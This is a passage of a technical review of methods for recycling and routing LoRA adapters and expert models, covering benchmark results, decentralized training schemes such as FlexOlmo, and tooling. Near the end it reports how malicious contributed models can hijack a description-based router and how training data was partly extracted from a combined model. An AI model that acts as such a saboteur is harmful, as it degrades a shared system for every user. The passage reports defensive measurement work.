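| Method | Family | Extra demand on contributors | Data used to build the router | Decides for |
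|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHATGOOSE | No explicit router training | Train gates | None beyond each contributor's own | Each token at each module |
| Arrow | No explicit router training | None | None | Each token at each module |
| LoraHub | Target-task tuning | None | Examples of the target task | A whole task |
| LoraRetriever | Embedding comparison | Share training data | The experts' training data | A whole query |

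### Data access and missing comparisons

Yadav and colleagues treat data access as a primary consideration in choosing a method for a given setting. Methods that need labeled examples of the target task can't improve zero-shot generalization, and most public adapters can't be used with methods that need the experts' training data, because they are released without it.

Data access also determines what a method has to beat. If a method assumes that contributors share their data, its developers should report how well multitask training on that data performs. In that case, MoErging saves only the computation used to train the experts. Similarly, anyone with examples of the target task could train a new LoRA on them, so LoraHub and similar methods that reuse old LoRAs should outperform that new LoRA.

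Microsoft's *Toward modular models*, a blog post about the survey, lists benefits that people hope to get from modular models. For example, a hospital could contribute an expert without revealing patient data, and developers could remove a module if they found it had been trained on copyrighted text. The post adds that these benefits depend on keeping training data private, and that some of the surveyed methods don't allow this.

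According to the survey's classifications, few methods fit the original idea of recycling whatever people upload. Of the 29 entries, only Arrow always works with ordinary training, private data and no dataset for the router. One option in Airoboros, an open-source tool, also meets these conditions by giving a language model a written description of each expert and having it choose among them.

Yadav and colleagues argue that methods in the same family should usually be compared with one another, but found that they rarely are. Among the embedding methods, only LoraRetriever had been tested against an earlier one, AdapterSoup. Most of the papers cited only a small fraction of the others. Yadav and colleagues say this is partly because most of the methods appeared within about a year, and partly because their assumptions and test setups differ. They ran no experiments of their own, so the survey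 doesn't show which method in a family works best.

The survey calls the differences within a family "relatively superficial" compared with how the router is built. That seems wrong for PHATGOOSE and Arrow, which it puts in the same family. Only Arrow can use existing adapters, because PHATGOOSE requires gate training, and this is a large difference if data access matters most.

### Training-free routers after Arrow

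Arrow keeps only one direction from each LoRA, although a LoRA of rank 16 can respond to 16. *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks* (2025) identifies this lost information as a source of routing errors. Arrow's successor, SpectR, uses all the directions, which amounts to scoring a LoRA by the length of its whole correction, BAu. According to *SEQR* (2025), this makes SpectR more accurate than Arrow, but scoring takes more computation as the rank grows. LAG compromises by using Arrow to shortlist LoRAs and SpectR to choose among them.

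In *Parametric Memory Decoding for Zero-Shot Routing in LoRA-Based External Parametric Memory*, Ji, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often training-free routers find the LoRA trained for a given query. In a library of task LoRAs for Llama 3.1 8B, Arrow found the right one 15.8% of the time and SpectR 35.8%. Their own router, PMDRouter, which divides the strength of a LoRA's response by the overall size of its update, reached 66.3%. A search for similar text, which training-free routers are meant to make unnecessary, reached 88.4%. The test is harsh on Arrow, which mixes several LoRAs token by token and was not built to choose a single LoRA for a whole query. It also gives little evidence about performance on new tasks, for which the library has no right LoRA.

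*LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) selects LoRAs by the direction of their corrections rather than the strength. It takes about 20 examples from each LoRA's training data, averages their activations at each module, and passes the average through the LoRA. The direction of the resulting correction is the LoRA's prototype. For each query, LoRAWeaver averages the query's activations, passes the average through every LoRA in the library, and picks the three LoRAs whose corrections are closest in direction to their prototypes. It chooses separately at each module but uses the same choice for all tokens.

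The group tested LoRAWeaver on 48 public LoRAs for Llama 2, all trained by one team on FLAN tasks. To imitate new tasks, they removed the LoRA trained on each query's task. With the 7-billion-parameter model, LoRAWeaver then averaged 47.7, compared with 46.9 for SpectR and 46.0 for LoraRetriever. With the 13-billion-parameter model, it averaged 54.5, compared with 44.2 for SpectR and 47.0 for LoraRetriever. When every LoRA was available, LoraRetriever beat LoRAWeaver on the smaller model, 52.1 to 50.2, but scored lower on the larger one.

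D Souza and colleagues attribute LoRAWeaver's performance to its use of direction. When they scored LoRAs by the strength of the response instead, the smaller model's average fell by 13.3 points in the test with every LoRA available. But SpectR also scores by strength, and it finished only two points behind LoRAWeaver in the same test, so strength can work far better than that experiment suggests.

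LoRAWeaver needs no training, but unlike Arrow it does need data. Someone with access to each LoRA's training data has to compute the prototypes, so it is closer to PHATGOOSE without the gate training. Contributors could compute the prototypes themselves and share only those, though D Souza and colleagues warn that a prototype made from so few examples might reveal something about the private data. PMDRouter also uses statistics from training data to calibrate its scores.

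## Tests on public adapters and the needs of decentralized development

For most of the libraries so far, a single research team trained every adapter with the same settings. Liu and colleagues, who include Raffel, tested the original idea more directly in 2026 by collecting LoRAs that strangers had uploaded to Hugging Face. They chose Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct as the base model because it had the most public LoRAs at the time. They removed uploads that had no license information, used unusual LoRA features or contained corrupted values, which left 958. These varied far more than the adapters in a laboratory's library do. Their ranks ran from 4 to 512, and some adapted nearly every weight matrix while others adapted only two per layer.

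### Recycling 958 public LoRAs

The group tested *adaptive merging*, which tunes the weights of a merge on examples of the target task. They used 100 labeled examples from each of 62 tasks, including science questions, math word problems and sorting tweets by topic. Recycling has to beat the *target-task LoRA*, a new LoRA trained on the same examples.

After trying many variants, Liu and colleagues settled on a method that scores every public LoRA on the target examples and keeps the best 30. At each module, the merged model then computes

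Wu + α₁B₁A₁u + … + α₃₀B₃₀A₃₀u

and gradient descent sets the weights α, separately for each module. Unlike a router's weights, they stay the same for every input. The group also tested other researchers' methods, including LoraHub and a similar one called AdaMerging, both of which took 30 LoRAs at random. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with and without the target-task LoRA among those being merged.

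| Method | Without target-task LoRA | With target-task LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' method | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| The same, with random values in the recycled LoRAs | – | 67.2 |
| AdaMerging | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| LoraHub | 56.3 | 66.3 |
| Plain averaging of 30 LoRAs | 49.6 | 53.6 |
| Arrow with 30 LoRAs | 47.1 | 61.3 |
| No merging | 46.7 (base model) | 65.7 (target-task LoRA alone) |

Recycling raised accuracy from 46.7 to 65.2, slightly below the 65.7 that a new LoRA reached from the same 100 examples. Merging the new LoRA with the recycled ones raised accuracy to 67.5, which is 1.8 points more than the new LoRA alone.

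The other LoRAs' training seems to contribute little even to that small gain. Liu and colleagues kept the target-task LoRA but replaced the values in the other 30 with random numbers of about the same size. These random LoRAs could not contain knowledge from anyone's data, yet accuracy was 67.2, a loss of only 0.3 of the 1.8 points gained.

They suspect that merging acts here as *regularization*, which is anything that stops a model from fitting its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. A LoRA trained on 100 examples is prone to such overfitting. But when they applied standard regularizers to the target-task LoRA, the best result was only 65.9, so if merging is a regularizer, it is an unusually good one. Another possible explanation is that merging also readjusts the strength of the target-task LoRA at every module. Tuning those strengths alone, with no other LoRAs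 present, would help to separate the two explanations, though under either explanation random LoRAs provided nearly all of the benefit.

The pattern held on a second base model, Qwen3-4B, with 1,956 public LoRAs. But with 10 target examples instead of 100, recycled LoRAs did better than random ones, and merging them without a new LoRA scored 57.8, compared with 54.6 for the new LoRA alone. So recycling may still be worthwhile for people with very little data.

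### When knowledge does transfer

Earlier papers had reported much larger gains from reusing adapters. To find out why, Liu and colleagues replaced the public library with their own 62 target-task LoRAs. For each task, they merged its LoRA with the other LoRAs that scored best on that task. This consistently beat merging with public LoRAs, so *positive transfer*, where learning one task improves another, does happen.

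They then left out the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most helpful LoRAs from other tasks and used the next best instead. Accuracy fell steadily until it was almost the same as with random LoRAs, so transfer seems to need a LoRA trained on a task closely related to the target. The 62 tasks include one language-inference test in six languages, so for some of them the group's own library contained LoRAs trained on very closely related tasks. Researchers who train and test a library on the same collection of tasks will often have such LoRAs without planning to.

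Closely related LoRAs may be rare among the 958 uploads, or the selection method may miss them. Liu and colleagues also consider that LoRAs made by other people might not combine well with a new one because they were trained differently.

These results mainly concern merging with labeled examples of the target task. PHATGOOSE was designed for tasks without any, and the group could not have tested it on ordinary uploads, which have no gates. Arrow was the only token-level router in the study. Without the target-task LoRA, it scored 47.1, hardly above the base model, but it was routing among 30 LoRAs picked at random. When the group picked the 30 by their accuracy on the target examples, Arrow reached 56.4, still well below a new LoRA, and this selection used labels that a zero-shot router would not have. On Qwen3-4B, Arrow lowered the score from the unmodified model's 57.8 to 20.4. Arrow's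 results count against routing ordinary uploads by their parameters alone, but they don't refute zero-shot routing with trained gates.

### Why separate facts do not form a chain

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a model that combined a LoRA about marriages with one about places of residence rarely answered two-step questions about people's spouses, even with 70 billion parameters.

Their explanation treats a LoRA as an entry in a lookup table. The matrix A detects the activation that a certain question produces, and B pushes the model towards the answer. "Who is Ann's spouse?" matches the first LoRA, which pushes towards "Ben", and "Where does Ben live?" matches the second, which pushes towards "London". "Where does Ann's spouse live?" doesn't mention Ben, so the model has to find him first and then use him as the input to the second lookup. Adding the two LoRAs together doesn't create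 that sequence. The combined question partly resembles what each LoRA was trained on, so the model gets a blend of the two pushes.

Chen and colleagues proved this for two LoRAs that each change a single fact, in a very simplified one-layer model. That is a serious restriction, because a model with many layers could in principle find Ben in an early layer and London in a later one, or write "Ben" down and continue from there. The proof doesn't rule out either route. The evidence that large models also fail comes from the experiments, in which each LoRA held many facts of one kind.

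Chen and colleagues greatly reduced this failure by adding the same practice material to both LoRAs' training. They invented people and places and wrote questions about where spouses live, with answers worked out step by step. None of this material contained the answers to the test questions. With Arrow combining the two LoRAs, accuracy rose from under 10% to between 73.5% and 95.1%, depending on the model. Practice questions involving other relations, such as where someone's spouse studies, also helped a great deal. The same two-step questions hardly helped without the written-out steps.

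So the LoRAs could supply the facts once both had been trained on the right kind of reasoning. This is encouraging for contributors who can agree on shared training material. It is much less useful for reusing existing LoRAs, because the people who uploaded them did not know which questions others would later want to answer with them.

Combining adapters can also make a capable model worse. A 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics scored 68% on harder versions of school math problems without adapters. It scored 34% with the average of two LoRAs trained on easier versions, and 27% with Arrow. Chen and colleagues suspect that the LoRAs, which were trained on solutions in plain language, suppressed the model's tendency to calculate with code.

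### A more hopeful result with public adapters

Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, report better results from a large public library. Their router, LORAUTER, tests adapters on a list of reference tasks, each with up to 200 labeled examples, rather than inferring what each adapter is for from its parameters or training data. To save computation, it tests every adapter on a few examples, drops the weaker ones, and tests the rest on more, ending with one adapter for each reference task.

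When a query arrives, a small text model finds the three reference tasks whose examples most resemble the query. LORAUTER then adds up the corrections from those tasks' adapters, giving more weight to the closer matches.

The group collected 1,567 public adapters for Llama 2 7B and used them to test LORAUTER on 48 tasks, each time removing the query's own task from the reference list. LORAUTER averaged 85.7% of the score of a LoRA trained specifically for the task. It averaged 88.4% with 48 adapters that the group had trained itself, excluding the one for the query's task. Using the much larger and messier public collection therefore lowered the average by less than three percentage points.

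LORAUTER needs no examples of the target task, but it needs labeled examples of many other tasks. In this test, the 47 remaining reference tasks could supply up to 9,400 labeled examples. Those tasks came from the same collection as the target task, so they probably often included a closely related one. Someone with that much data could train a single LoRA on all of it, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this would be a strong baseline. Dhasade and colleagues compared LORAUTER only with other ways of reusing adapters, and ran none of those other methods on the public library.

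The base models may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Unlike Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, Llama 2 7B was not trained to follow instructions, so almost any adapter that teaches it to answer in the expected form could help. Random-valued adapters would be a useful check on LORAUTER too.

### Experts trained to fit together

Contributors can avoid many of these problems if they agree on a method before they start. *FlexOlmo*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities, shows how this can work for organizations that can't share their data. Its acknowledgements thank Raffel for discussion and feedback.

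Each data owner starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters. The owner copies the part of each layer that will become an expert and places the copy beside the original in a small mixture of experts. The owner then trains the copy on private data while the original and all the shared parts stay frozen. Each new expert therefore learns to work alongside the public one, which makes it more likely to work with other owners' experts.

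The owner also trains a vector that scores how well a token suits the new expert, much like a PHATGOOSE gate. The owners' vectors, stacked together, form the router. Because training compares each private expert only with the public one, the private experts' scores are lowered slightly so that they aren't chosen too easily once there are many. An owner can withdraw by having the expert and its vector deleted, and nobody has to retrain the rest.

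In a test with one public and three other datasets, the combined model averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on the datasets together averaged 46.3 with the same computation, and 51.5 with twice the computation and all of the data. A simpler version whose experts had not trained alongside the public one averaged 38.8. With seven private experts, the average rose from the public model's 42.4 to 52.4. That is a relative gain of about 24%, so the source of the 41% in the abstract is unclear.

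These results are stronger than anything from recycled LoRAs, but the contributors have to do much more. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, far more than most people who upload adapters could manage. Some of the "closed" datasets were stand-ins, such as news articles from public web pages. To get the best scores, the researchers also tuned the router on public text chosen to resemble the private data. Sharing an expert can also reveal a little of its training data. In one attack, the researchers recovered 0.7% of the sampled math documents from the combined model, compared with 0.1% from a model that had not been trained on them.

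The size of the experts is another obstacle, which one successor addresses by returning to low-rank adapters. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), researchers at the University of Southern Denmark and the company Ordbogen built FlexMoRE, which replaces most of the full-size experts with adapters. Its best version outperformed a FlexOlmo-style model while using less than a third as many parameters. Reasoning tasks needed higher-rank adapters than knowledge tasks did.

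Ai2's follow-up, BAR, extends separate training to the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions, reason and use tools. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that freezing all the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, made the experts significantly worse at these stages. BAR lets contributors change some shared layers, averages the different versions, and then trains only the router. The experts can adapt more this way, but someone has to run that last step after the contributions arrive.

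### Combining 61 contributed models

For *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 236 researchers for whole language models instead of adapters and received 61. They then used 14 existing methods to combine up to 32 of the best. Some methods route each query to one model, others have models revise one another's answers, and others merge parameters. Before merging parameters, the group trained models with a common architecture to imitate the contributed ones.

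The best systems beat the comparison models by up to 15.4% across 15 tasks. The comparison models included Llama 3.1 405B, which has more than twice as many parameters as the 32 contributions combined. Most of them date from around 2024, to match the age of the contributions, so the result is weak evidence of how the systems would compare with today's best models. There is better evidence that variety helps, because with the number of models fixed at eight, the most varied sets scored 13.8% higher on average than the least varied.

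Adding contributors did not reliably improve simple routing and sometimes made it worse, as happened to PHATGOOSE on one benchmark when its library grew. The three best methods all trained the contributed models further, which counts against the hope that people can upload a frozen expert and leave the rest to a router. Feng and colleagues also point out that they assembled and ran every system themselves, so only the contributions were decentralized.

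### Software, trust and records

Yadav and colleagues noted in their survey that people use very few MoErging methods in practice. Many lack software that a non-specialist could run, and it is often unclear which method suits a given purpose. Hugging Face makes it easy to share a model, but has few features for communities to keep improving one together. Yadav and colleagues would like a platform where users can repeatedly train experts cheaply and share them to improve the common system.

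Such a platform would have to decide which experts to keep. Lotfi and colleagues could identify the redundant LoRAs in their library only because they had data from every task. Scores on ordinary benchmarks may be a poor substitute for that data. Feng and colleagues found no consistent link between how much a model added to a combined system and how well it did alone.

Yadav and colleagues also ask how to detect a contributor who wants to sabotage the system, and Feng and colleagues measured how much harm such a contributor could do. When two of eight models were malicious, a router that chose models based on their descriptions lost up to 73% of its accuracy, because it sent most queries to a malicious model. Methods that combined answers from all the models lost much less. PHATGOOSE could have a weakness similar to the router's, since contributors supply their own gates. Even if the gates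 were standardized, a saboteur could aim one at very common activations.

Git-Theta, the tool from Raffel's group, extends Git, the program that most software developers use to track changes, so that it can also track a model's parameters. Contributors can keep a shared history of a model without depending on one central website. This provides the version control that Raffel asked for in 2021, but maintainers can't use a history of changes to judge whether a new expert is any good or when a router should use it.

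Liu and colleagues call for standard descriptions of public LoRAs, clear licenses, and training records. In their own study, they had to exclude every LoRA without license information, and sparse records on the rest made it hard to tell whether the library lacked relevant LoRAs or had ones that did not combine well. Even a short note of the training data and settings would let researchers check for related tasks before merging LoRAs.
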